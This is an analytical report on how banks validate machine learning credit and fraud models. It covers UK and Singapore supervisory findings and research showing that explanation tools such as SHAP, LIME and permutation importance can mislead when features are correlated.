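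Banks sort their models into tiers, usually by materiality and complexity, and the tier determines how deeply and how often models are validated. The PRA compared firms' tiering policies with the model inventories they had submitted, and some did not match. In the PRA's example, a firm's policy classed every machine learning model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory listed such models as low.

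Anyone who can read a policy and a spreadsheet could have caught this error, so it is poor evidence that validators lack technical skill. The PRA did not give the cause. The entry may have been older than the policy, the model's owner may have filled in the form without checking, or someone may have wanted a quicker review. The error still affects who reviews the model. A bank might employ an excellent machine learning validator but never send her the boosted model, because the inventory lists it as simple.

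The PRA also warned that rating models individually can understate their combined risk. Suppose a bank uses one boosted model design for credit cards in eight countries. Each portfolio is small, so each model gets a low rating and a light review. If the design handles missing income data badly, all eight models will be wrong, and every review may miss the flaw. The PRA gave this risk as a reason for "adequate challenge to the tiering approaches", which means that someone has to question the ratings before validation begins.

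### Tests whose assumptions fail

The PRA's comments on validation concern the statistical tests that reviewers run most often, such as cross-validation. For this test, a reviewer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats the process until each part has served as the test. The PRA called such techniques foundational but warned that they rely on assumptions, such as independence and stationarity, that often do not hold for machine learning and very large datasets.

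Records are independent when one carries no information about another. Suppose a bank has twelve monthly records for each borrower and splits all the records at random into five parts. The chance that one borrower's twelve records all land in the same part is about one in 49 million, so practically every borrower is in both the training data and the test data. A boosted model with enough trees can learn to identify individual borrowers by their combination of income, postcode and age of account, and memorising them raises its test score. A scorecard with twelve coefficients can memorise little, so a validator could have run the same test on scorecards for years without much harm.

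Stationarity means that the process behind the data stays the same over time. If the data is split at random, a reviewer may train the model on loans from 2023 and test it on loans from 2021. That test doesn't measure how well the model performs when next year's customers behave differently from this year's.

Validators can correct both faults with well-known methods, by keeping all of a borrower's records in either the training set or the test set and by reserving the latest period for testing. If a bank does neither, its validators lack the skill, or perhaps the time, to do so.

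The PRA raised a harder problem with data that do not represent the customers a model will score. If a bank trains a model on branch customers and then starts lending online, no way of splitting its data can reveal the weakness, because every part will contain only branch customers. The bank needs data from online customers, which it won't have until it starts lending to them. Even an expert can't fix this, though a good one would notice what was missing and ask the bank to lend online on a small scale at first.

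The PRA added that firms often test their models on clean, well-curated data and then use them in noisy, changing or adversarial conditions, so the test results are too optimistic. Fraud detection is an example of an adversarial setting, because fraudsters try to evade the model.

The slides don't cover vendor-supplied models, which the surveys found firms understood least. The PRA's findings therefore cover only the part of the competence gap that involves models whose code and data the banks hold themselves.

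### Monitoring every six months

When a bank's tests before launch are weak, it depends on monitoring to catch problems afterwards. Firms often told the PRA that how frequently they monitored a model depended on its tier, but their policies generally set no numerical expectations or limits. The PRA concluded that firms were not monitoring AI and machine learning models often enough. It gave the example of a six-month monitoring interval for a dynamic model, which recalibrates itself as new data arrive. At that interval, a fraud model that recalibrates weekly would go through about 26 versions between checks.

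This finding compounds the one about ratings. If the inventory wrongly lists a boosted model as low complexity, the model may end up in a lower tier, and a bank that sets monitoring frequency by tier will then monitor it less often.

Most of the remedies the PRA suggested require little understanding of the model. Firms could keep a running total of changes too small to trigger a review on their own, set numerical triggers for revalidation, and have a fallback model approved and ready, with a kill switch for extreme cases. A bank whose validators are weak in machine learning could operate all of these once someone had chosen the triggers. Choosing them takes skill, because people will come to ignore a trigger so tight that it goes off every month, and one that is too loose won't go off until the bank has already lost money.

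The PRA went too far in describing performance degradation as "a consequence of poor model development testing". Poor testing can cause degradation, but a credit model that passed every reasonable test in 2019 could still have gone wrong in 2020, when lockdowns and payment holidays changed which borrowers fell behind. If supervisors treat every decline as a failure of testing, they will sometimes blame reviewers for failing to predict the future, and they will overestimate how much of the problem better reviewers could solve.

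### A warning about the reviewers' own tools

The PRA's most serious message for validators was its warning to the firms that using explanation tools such as SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots "is likely to mislead regarding importance of different features", and therefore about how the model behaves. Partial dependence plots show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies.

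The PRA's reason is that these techniques assume the features are independent or at least uncorrelated, and features in real bank data rarely are. For example, customers with high incomes tend to have high credit limits and large balances. When features are correlated, a tool may have trouble working out how much each one contributes. Important features then shift up and down the ranking, and a feature that hardly matters can come out near the top. Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, two of the PRA's quantitative modelling staff, had found the problem in a simulation.

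Validators therefore need to know more than how to read a SHAP chart. One who reads it exactly as a course taught could still approve a model for the wrong reason. A better-trained validator would check the correlations first and know when to distrust the ranking, but still wouldn't know which features matter. The PRA offered no replacement for the tools. It recommended weighing performance against complexity and explainability when choosing a model, and noted that a simpler technique may be more appropriate where machine learning adds little.

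The warning also matters for the ratings, because SS1/23 treats explainability as part of complexity. A developer can use a tidy SHAP chart to argue that a model is explainable and so deserves a lower rating. If the chart is unreliable, the bank could then skip the tests that would have shown this.

The PRA's one-line message is broader than its reasoning supports. If the tools fail because features are correlated, they should fail less where the correlations are weak, and a validator can measure those correlations. The slides do not say how strong a correlation has to be before the ranking becomes useless, and finding out would require experiments.

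### Good practice in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had looked at similar questions a year earlier. It reviewed selected banks' AI model risk management in mid-2024 and published the results that December as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS wanted to collect good practices that other institutions could copy, so the absence of failures in its paper is not evidence that the banks had none.

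Taken at face value, the MAS paper gives the most favourable official verdict on validators' competence. MAS wrote that banks had equipped their validation functions "with the skills and incentives needed" to review AI independently, and that they were investing in technical expertise. It did not publish how many specialists the banks had, what those specialists knew, or whether they had found faults that developers missed. The statement shows that the banks were spending money on the problem, but it is much weaker evidence that they had solved it.

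Most banks rationed independent validation according to risk. One bank sent all its AI to independent validation but varied the depth. Most of the others required it only for AI of higher risk materiality and had the rest peer reviewed, usually by another development team in the same unit or reporting line.

A peer reviewer builds machine learning models himself and may well understand a boosted model better than the average validator. But he shares a manager with the person whose work he is checking, and she may later check his. Peer review therefore eases a shortage of skill but gives up some independence, and effective challenge requires both. This trade-off is sensible for a model that sorts customer feedback, but it becomes risky when a model's rating is wrong. In Britain, a model wrongly rated as simple may get a lighter validation. Under the arrangement at most of the Singapore banks,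 a model rated too low would get no independent validation.

All the banks had added a section on explainability to their development standards. Some set a minimum level for each use, and MAS cited credit decisions as a use that could need the strictest standard. Other banks let a model's users and owners decide how much explainability was acceptable, provided they justified the decision. A validator at one of those banks who thinks a model is too hard to explain has no fixed standard to cite and can only set their own opinion against the owner's, which is already in the approved documents.

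The banks also gave validators a say in what performance was acceptable. MAS wrote that developers and validators should agree on the thresholds for acceptable results, and that when validators find a problem, developers typically propose a fix and validators agree to it before launch. This works well when validators know as much as developers, but a validator who doesn't know what accuracy a good fraud model can reach will probably accept the developer's threshold.

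#### Where the two supervisors differ

The banks in Singapore generally required developers to use explanation tools to identify a model's key features, assess whether those features made intuitive sense, and justify keeping any that did not. MAS presented this as good practice and named SHAP and LIME as common methods. It also described boosted tree models as explainable because one can rank their features by importance. Ten months later, the PRA warned its own firms that such rankings were likely to mislead them.

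A bank with offices in both cities could therefore follow the practice that MAS commended and produce the kind of chart that the PRA distrusts. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a validator can use the chart to find questions for the developer. If an odd feature ranks high, such as the age of a customer's phone number, it is worth discussing even if the ranking is unreliable. But a chart with no odd features should not reassure the validator, because an important feature may be ranked too low to be noticed. MAS's paper recommends the check without distinguishing between using it to raise questions and using it for reassurance.

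Some of the Singapore banks required developers who wanted a complex model to build a simpler challenger model and show how much better the complex one performed. This avoids the problem because a validator can check that comparison without any explanation tool.

MAS was also unusual in separating two of the causes of the competence gap, though only for generative AI. The first was a lack of access to information. Banks mostly obtained these models ready-trained from outside providers, and might not have details of the training data or the provider's tests. The second was a general lack of established methods for explaining these models' outputs, which would remain even if the providers published everything. MAS contrasted generative AI with conventional AI models, which the banks' own developers often built and trained. The access problem that dominates the British surveys may therefore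 have been smaller for the older machine learning models in these banks.

MAS also found that vendors might not notify banks of model changes the vendors considered immaterial, and that banks were adding contract clauses to require notification. Vendors judge whether a change is immaterial using knowledge of the model that validators lack.

#### From good practice to guidelines

MAS used the review to develop formal expectations, which it proposed in November 2025. The announcement, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), included an expectation that institutions' "capabilities and capacities are adequate for their use of AI". Before the guidelines were final, a MAS-led consortium of 24 financial institutions and other partners produced a set of practical handbooks, including a 173-page operational handbook. The Business Times'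 *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (2026) describes these handbooks and a planned working group to build further capabilities.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Institutions should meet the first phase from October 2027 and the second by October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that the first phase covers board oversight, identifying AI and assessing how much risk each use carries. The second covers sufficient staff capability and controls such as testing and explainability.

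In 2024, Singapore's financial regulator credited banks' validation teams with the necessary skills, but it has given institutions until 2028 to make sure their staff are adequately skilled. The two are compatible because the guidelines apply to every financial institution in Singapore, including small ones that were not in the review. The order of the phases is more awkward, because institutions will have to rate the risk of their AI systems a year before they must have staff who can judge complexity well. Most of the reviewed banks considered a system's complexity in such ratings, along with its impact and the bank's reliance on it. The ratings will determine how much scrutiny each system gets.

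MAS says that an institution that can't get enough assurance from the vendor of a system it buys should add compensating controls. If it still can't bring the risk within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the system. A validator who can't see inside a vendor's fraud score therefore has options to recommend other than approval.

### Caution in the second line

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with firms on what was holding back their use of AI. One was for challenger banks and larger banks focused on the UK, one for global systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the world's financial system) and one for insurers. The summary, published in February 2026, is anonymous, and the Bank did not check what firms said against any files.

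The Bank of England gave two possible reasons for the second line's caution, which may delay the deployment of AI. One was a shortage of AI skills, and the other was a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Hiring would ease the shortage but might do little to reduce the paperwork, because even an expert who understands a model well may spend weeks documenting their reasoning for examiners.

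Participants had mixed views on whether the second line is too cautious. The length of the delays can't settle the question without data on how many of the delayed models had faults that justified the wait. The Bank reported no such data, but a bank could collect it from its own validation records.

Several participants went further and said that the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agentic systems spread. They said its emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings, meaning how inputs map to outputs, "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. They wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what the wider system does.

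In this report's terms, these participants were claiming a lack of method. The claim is plausible for a large language model, and MAS had reached much the same view a year earlier. It's a weaker reason to stop trying with a boosted credit model, which a developer can constrain, a reviewer can test case by case, and a bank can replace with a simpler one. The roundtable summary does not distinguish sharply between these models, and a bank could easily use an argument about chatbots to excuse a validation team that never learned gradient boosting.

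The firms also had an interest in the answer, because they were there to discuss what slowed their use of AI, and a rule that validators need not understand a model would speed it up. They may still have been right, but their interest is a reason to examine what they proposed to rely on instead. A bank that gave up on understanding its models in 2025 would have relied on controls that the PRA had just criticised. Only weeks before the discussion, the PRA had told firms that the assumptions behind their routine tests often fail and that they were not monitoring often enough.

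Testing and monitoring need no less skill, because someone still has to work out which failures to test for. The participants' other usual safeguard, having a person approve each decision, was also weakening. The Bank recorded that agentic AI challenged this idea of a human in the loop.

Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But some asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice they had seen, or to convene experts who could agree on what good practice is. These requests suggest that at least some firms could not tell whether a validation of these systems was adequate. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Bank intended to repeat the roundtables that year and to build on SS1/23, drawing on what it had learned about good practice.

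### Firms with no way to object

The FCA met the request for examples first, publishing a collection of good and poor practice with 20 brief case studies on 19 October 2026. The material comes from its supervisory work, its dealings with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems under its supervision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) quotes the FCA's description of the good examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive". Firms that volunteer for a regulator's test programme are probably more careful than average, while firms that come to a supervisor's attention may be less careful, and the net effect of these two biases can't be calculated.

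Little in the collection concerns technical knowledge. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA counted trained oversight functions among its examples of good governance. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and had no clear route for challenging decisions when risks emerged. Some also lacked formal processes to test, challenge and approve uses of AI.

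These failures have more to do with staff's influence than with their competence. A firm of this kind might employ someone who could find the fault in its model in an afternoon, but nobody asks her to look, and she has no committee to report it to. If she is asked a year after launch, the business already depends on the system and her objection is harder to accept. The FCA also oversees thousands of small firms that are not banks, many of which have nothing like a second line, so these findings may have little bearing on the validation team of a large lender.

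The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA saw many firms still under-investing in governance, and that some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The second point agrees with the PRA's observation about dynamic models, which concerned a different set of firms.

The FCA was more relaxed than the PRA about explanation. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it acknowledged that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, and it was concerned about firms that focus solely on how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. It was discussing what customers need to understand, such as when a firm is using AI, what the AI's limits are and what to do if something goes wrong. A bank could tell a declined applicant all of this while nobody on its staff knew whether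 the score was sound, which a validator needs to know, and it would be a mistake to read the FCA's tolerance as permission for that.

### How much the supervisors know

Examiners need some of the same knowledge as the validators whose work they assess, and supervisors recruit from the same small pool of people as the banks. There is little public evidence of how competent examiners are. The PRA's slides offer some clues, because some of its findings required much more expertise than others. An examiner can compare a policy with an inventory, or look up how often a firm monitors its models, without knowing any machine learning, but the warning about explanation tools required original research.

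The PRA has people who understand these models well, and in late 2025 they were telling chief risk officers about a weakness in tools that most AI-using firms already relied on. But the expertise of two researchers in a specialist team doesn't show what the supervisor who visits a given bank can do. Both points that the PRA labelled as observations of firms are ones an examiner can make from documents. The examiners may have lacked the skill to go further, but it is equally possible that the PRA never planned to examine the models themselves, since it called the exercise a governance review.

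The Treasury Committee had described the Bank's approach to AI in finance as "wait and see", which Breeden rejected. Her letter lists surveys, roundtables, a public-private consortium whose work includes explainability in generative AI, and AI's place among the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026. It gives no figure for how many supervisors could judge the validation of a boosted model.

Both British regulators are also adopting AI themselves. The PRA is exploring large language models to extract data and let supervisors query it in ordinary language. The Paypers reports that the FCA is building tools to oversee 60,000 firms that come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028, and an automated agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. Such tools could free examiners' time for harder work, or help them check hundreds of firms at once for inventories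 that contradict policies. Examiners would still have to judge whether a validator was right to accept a SHAP chart, and the regulators will need somebody to validate the tools.

Supervisors depend heavily on the firms they supervise to learn what good validation looks like. The agenda for the PRA's October sessions gave 20 minutes to the presentation and 80 to a discussion of firms' challenges and the guidance they needed. MAS gathered its good practices from banks, and financial institutions helped write the handbooks that now accompany its guidelines. This is a reasonable way to learn, because the banks have the models and most of the experience. It works best when the gap is one of skill, where some banks are ahead and the others can copy them. If no bank knows how to validate a certain kind of model, a supervisor can still collect and publish the best current practice, and readers may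 mistake it for a method that works.

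## Tests of the explanation tools validators rely on

Most firms in Britain that use AI already run explanation tools, which the PRA has warned are likely to mislead. SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance are four common tools that change the inputs to a finished model and record what happens to its score. They differ in which inputs they change and what they compare the new score with, and a validator who doesn't know these details can't tell what a tool's chart means.

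### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between one customer's prediction and the average prediction.

Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, explain the rule with a loan model that has three features: income, loan size and monthly credit card payments. To find income's contribution for one applicant, the software goes through every combination of the other features, which are neither, loan size alone, card payments alone, and both. For each combination it computes the predicted probability of default with and without income. The SHAP value of income is a weighted average of the four differences:

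$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[\,p(S\cup\{j\}) - p(S)\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every combination of features that leaves out feature $j$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and $p(S)$ is the prediction from those features alone. The fraction is the weight, which equals the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution when the features are added one at a time in random order.

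Suppose a model predicts risk from income, loan size and card payments. Adding income lowers the predicted risk by 3 percentage points when it is added first, by 1 point after loan size, by 5 points after card payments, and by 6 points after both. SHAP averages these changes with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the SHAP value of income is minus 4 points.

A validator reads the sign and size of each feature's value for one applicant. These values add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average prediction. To rank features across the whole model, the software averages each feature's absolute values over all customers. Alonso and Carbó point out that no other attribution method has this adding-up property together with three more: features that contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never changes the prediction gets none, and when two models are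 added together, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two models.

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. A model with twelve features has 2,048 combinations that leave out income, and a model with 100 features has about $6 \times 10^{29}$. General-purpose software therefore uses a sample of them, and the values it produces can change with the sample. A faster algorithm for tree-based models avoids this problem.

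Calculating $p(S)$ is harder. The bank trained its model on complete records, so the software can't leave income out and has to substitute other values for it. The choice of those values determines what the SHAP value means.

### Three simpler tools

LIME explains a model's prediction for one applicant at a time. It creates many artificial customers by varying the applicant's features, runs the model on them, and gives the most weight to those closest to the applicant. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. A validator can read the coefficients like a small scorecard that holds only for similar people. If missed payments have a coefficient of 0.02, one more missed payment raises the predicted risk by about two percentage points for applicants like this one. Someone has to decide how wide a neighbourhood of similar applicants to use, and no width is correct. A boosted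 model's output moves in jumps, so a narrow neighbourhood may contain no jumps, while a wide one averages several together.

To draw a partial dependence plot for income, the software sets income to £20,000 for every customer in a sample, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for £21,000, £22,000 and so on, then plots the averages as a curve. The validator reads the curve's direction and shape, which makes the plot the nearest substitute for the sign of a scorecard coefficient. Its weakness is that averaging would hide a reversal of income's effect among applicants new to their job.

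Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. To test income, for example, the software shuffles the income column so that each customer gets somebody else's income, then records how far accuracy falls. The validator gets a ranking of features for the whole model, which doesn't explain individual decisions or show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. Permutation importance is the only one of these four tools that requires data on what actually happened to each customer. Validators can therefore use it for credit and fraud models but hardly for money laundering models, because banks rarely find out which customers laundered money.

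All four tools can produce customers who could not exist. Shuffling the age column, for example, may turn someone with thirty years of employment into a 22-year-old. The training data contained no such people, so no data constrained the model's scores for them, yet the tools average those scores in with the rest.

### Two inputs that always agree

A simple example shows why correlation causes trouble. A model computes $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two inputs are always equal in the bank's data, perhaps because one system copies a figure from another. Both inputs average 0 across customers, and both are 1 for the customer in question. The model predicts 2 for this customer and 0 on average, so SHAP divides the difference of 2 between the inputs.

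Interventional SHAP fills a missing input with values from customers picked at random, whatever the other inputs are. If only $x_2$ is known, the software draws $x_1$ from the whole customer base, where it averages 0, and the prediction is 0. Once $x_1$ is known, the prediction is 2. Adding $x_1$ raises the prediction by 2 whether it is added first or second, and adding $x_2$ never changes it, so the method credits $x_1$ with 2 and $x_2$ with 0.

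Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation by filling in a missing input with values from customers who match on the known inputs. Every customer with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, so knowing $x_2$ alone already gives a prediction of 2. Whichever input is added first gets the full credit of 2, and the other gets none. Each input comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets an average credit of 1.

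Both answers are right, but to different questions. The interventional version shows which inputs the calculation uses. A validator who wants to know what happens if the feed for $x_2$ breaks needs this version, and the answer is that nothing happens. The conditional version shows how much each input reveals about the score. Suppose $x_2$ were a close stand-in for the applicant's sex. A validator checking for discrimination would want to know that scores follow it closely, even though the formula never touches it. A SHAP chart looks the same in both cases, so the validator has to check the software's settings. (Popular software for boosted trees also offers a variant that fills gaps from counts stored in the trees. It matches neither version exactly.)

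The same example shows how someone could fool a tool. Each model in the following table gives every real customer exactly the same score.

| Model | Interventional credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Conditional credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 |

Outcomes analysis can't distinguish these models, because they all make the same predictions. A developer who wanted to hide a model's reliance on $x_1$ could move the weight to its twin, and the interventional SHAP attribution for $x_1$ would then be zero. This can also happen without any intent to hide, since ordinary training can produce any of these models by chance. The differences between the models would matter if the copying failed and the two inputs took different values, so a validator has reason to want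 the interventional figures even though they are so easy to change.

A result like the one in the last row of the table occurs in practice. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gave one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative value, and sometimes spread the importance across both. To address this, the paper computed the correlations among the 25 top-ranked features and dropped the lower-ranked feature in each closely correlated pair. But it never dropped a top-ten feature, because doing so often made the model predict worse. Correlated pairs therefore remain among the features a validator would look at first.

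Switching to conditional SHAP helps only partly. *RelShap* (2026), which introduces a rival tool, tested existing tools on loan approvals with two features, age and life stage, where age fully determines life stage. The model's predictions for real applicants depended only on age. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose version, gave life stage more credit as impossible pairings of the two features gained influence. Conditional SHAP avoided most impossible pairings and was less sensitive to them, but it still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) supports this with a formal argument that, in models with interactions, the SHAP values of two features need not converge as the features become nearly identical, even under conditional definitions.

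### The Bank of England simulation

The research behind the PRA's warning appeared in June 2026 on a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, in a pattern meant to resemble credit data. The median absolute correlation was about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs were much more strongly correlated. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the researchers knew how much each feature truly mattered.

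They fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and applied all four explanation tools to each model. They then compared each tool's ranking of the top ten features with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

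With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every tool and barely varied. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. If a tool picks the right ten features but puts them in the wrong order, a coefficient of 0.5 means a typical feature is almost three places from its true rank. In many runs, features among the true top three dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no importance rose to the top. Cickovic and Serafino regard the second error as particularly harmful because people then invent a story about a variable that played no part.

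These results are bad, but it is less clear what caused them. The simulation compares each tool's explanation with the process that generated the data, while the tool explains the fitted model. The model may have learned a different mix of features from the true one, and the tool may then misdescribe the model. The simulation measures both errors together. Suppose $x_1$ alone drives default, $x_2$ is nearly its copy, and the boosted model happens to split mostly on $x_2$. A perfect tool would rank $x_2$ first, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

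Comparing the tools' rankings with the linear regression's fitted coefficients would have separated the tools' errors from the model's. If the features are on the same scale, interventional SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance all rank the features of a linear regression in the order of its coefficients. When these rankings differ from the true one, the error is in the regression, and a validator who read the coefficients instead would have made the same mistake. With 50,000 rows, a regression should make few such mistakes unless the data are very noisy or some features are near-duplicates.

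The simulation strongly supports the warning that validators should not read a feature ranking as a list of what makes borrowers default. It gives weaker support to the PRA's broader claim that the tools mislead about how the model behaves, because it did not measure the model's behaviour separately. The first warning matters for reviews of conceptual soundness because developers often defend a model by pointing out that its top features make sense, and the simulation suggests that this is poor evidence.

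It also does not establish that mild correlation is enough to cause the errors. The median correlation was mild, but the data also contained strongly correlated pairs, which may account for most of the errors. Testing several strengths of correlation, one at a time, would settle this and give validators the threshold that the PRA's slides lacked.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest mapping the correlations, grouping related variables (credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, for example) and reporting importance for each group. They admit that few machine learning teams work this way, and that with many correlated variables, defining the groups can become a research project in itself. They mention conditional SHAP and a causal version that needs a diagram of what causes what, but consider both too demanding and too fragile for routine use with many features. They prefer that reviewers examine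 how outputs respond to structured "what if" changes in the inputs, but leave the details for later. Validators already do something similar in sensitivity analysis.

### Earlier tests on credit data

Four years earlier, Alonso and Carbó, economists at Spain's central bank, had reached a more favourable view with a similar design. They built 250 artificial credit datasets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 applicants, 45 to 100 features and a default rate of 3% to 7%. They set each feature's importance by choosing how well it separated defaulters from other applicants and how much noise, missing data and extreme values it contained. They trained a boosted model and a neural network on each dataset and compared SHAP with permutation importance.

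Alonso and Carbó's score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two rankings overlap at each depth from the top down, with adjustable weight on the top. With about three-quarters of the weight on the top ten features, SHAP averaged 0.66 on the boosted model and permutation importance averaged 0.56. On the neural network both scored about 0.56, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Alonso and Carbó spread the weight over the whole list, SHAP reached 0.90 on the boosted model. That figure overstates SHAP's performance, because two lists of the same 70 features must overlap completely by the bottom, whatever their order.

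The paper describes the accuracy as reasonably high given the difficulty built into the task. In one dataset it shows in detail, SHAP ranked the most important feature correctly but placed the second and third at 10th and 15th. A validator who read only the top five would have missed two of the three most important features.

This happened with correlations of no more than 10% in either direction, a limit that Alonso and Carbó acknowledge and leave to later research, so correlation can't be the only source of error. Their data were full of noise and gaps, and model quality mattered too. In a smaller exercise with 120 boosted models, those that predicted better also had more accurate explanations. For SHAP, the correlation between the two improvements was 0.68. Like the Bank of England staff, Alonso and Carbó used the process that generated the data as their benchmark, so a tool would score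 worse if the model had learned the wrong features.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) avoided that problem by testing explanations against the fitted models themselves. The study, by the US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the researchers took 3,000 applicants whom a boosted model would reject and had each tool name four features that drove the rejection. Five software companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four sets of answers from free software.

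They then checked the answers in two ways. First, they found another applicant in the data who matched the rejected one on the four named features, and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something other than the four features must have caused the rejection. Second, they improved the four features and recorded how many rejected applicants the model would now approve. They used four features picked at random as the baseline. The table gives averages for the complex models, which were boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of features.

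| How the tool chose the four features | Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | Applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | Features shared by two such tools, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Picked at random | 33% | 2% | not reported |

SHAP clearly identified something real about these models. The features it identified also changed the predictions more than their closest correlates did, a comparison that the worked example gives reason to worry about. LIME was barely better than chance. It did better when applied to a plain logistic regression, where 18% of the matching applicants were accepted, compared with 27% for random features, but a reviewer can read that model's coefficients and hardly needs LIME.

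A small choice by the user also made a large difference. Some entrants ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so features that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for rejection. The model accepted 24% of the matching applicants for one of these entries and 6% for the worst entry that used only positive values, although both entries used the same family of tools. Blattner and Spiess conclude that no tool is best for every task and that a lender's choices in applying a tool matter a great deal.

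Even two good tools agreed on fewer than half of the four features. Much of the disagreement involved features with nearly the same meaning, such as the change in all outstanding balances and the change in retail card balances. When the researchers grouped features by the kind of information they contained, the overlap rose from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. They advise reading a named feature as standing for itself and the features correlated with it, much as Cickovic and Serafino recommend.

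The study also tested how well the tools explained changes in a model's behaviour on data from a different period, a task closer to a validator's usual work. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of the change, and others did no better than picking features at random.

The authors list most of the design's limits. The most important features in real data are unknown, so the tests can rank tools against each other and against chance, but they can't show that any tool found those features. The credit bureau hid many feature names, the models were less refined than those lenders use, and the study left out fraud reviews. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation helped fund the study.

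*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that a test can favour one explanation tool by construction. The test it examines replaces groups of an applicant's features with reference values and measures how closely the resulting drops in the credit score correspond to the features named in a rejection notice. The paper proves that the notice that does best on this test is always the one that lists the features with the largest SHAP values, computed against the same reference. A bank that compared tools this way would be certain to pick SHAP, whatever its data. Blattner and Spiess used different tests, but their second, which changes features and observes the prediction, is similar, so its design may account for some of SHAP's lead there. Their search for matching applicants uses real people, so SHAP's lead on that test is less likely to come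 from the test's design.

### The same accuracy, a different ranking

When a bank retrains a model, the new version usually predicts about as well as the old one, but its explanation may change. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. The models were about equally accurate. The chance that a model ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter ranged from 77.4% to 78.1%.

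The features at the top and bottom of the SHAP ranking were stable. Credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle varied widely. A feature recording that the customer had used revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st out of 79. Lin and Wang's summary measure of agreement, in which 1 means identical rankings, was still 0.98, so a validator who saw only that number would have missed the instability in the middle.

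The data are twenty years old and from one country, and the study covers one type of model with default settings. But the test takes little effort, and any validator with the developer's code and data could run it. In its guide, the European Central Bank already expects validators to check whether results stay stable when the random element changes, and SHAP ranks could be one of those results. Lin and Wang suggest extra scrutiny before a bank relies on an unstable feature in explanations to customers or reports to regulators.

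Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no better ranking method can remove this instability. Ideally, a feature ranking would be faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it stays the same when the model is retrained) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order). They argue that no ranking can have all three properties when features are correlated. If two features are interchangeable, training can produce one good model that relies mainly on the first and another that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put the features in opposite orders for the two models, so it can't be stable. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by declaring the features tied, which makes it incomplete.

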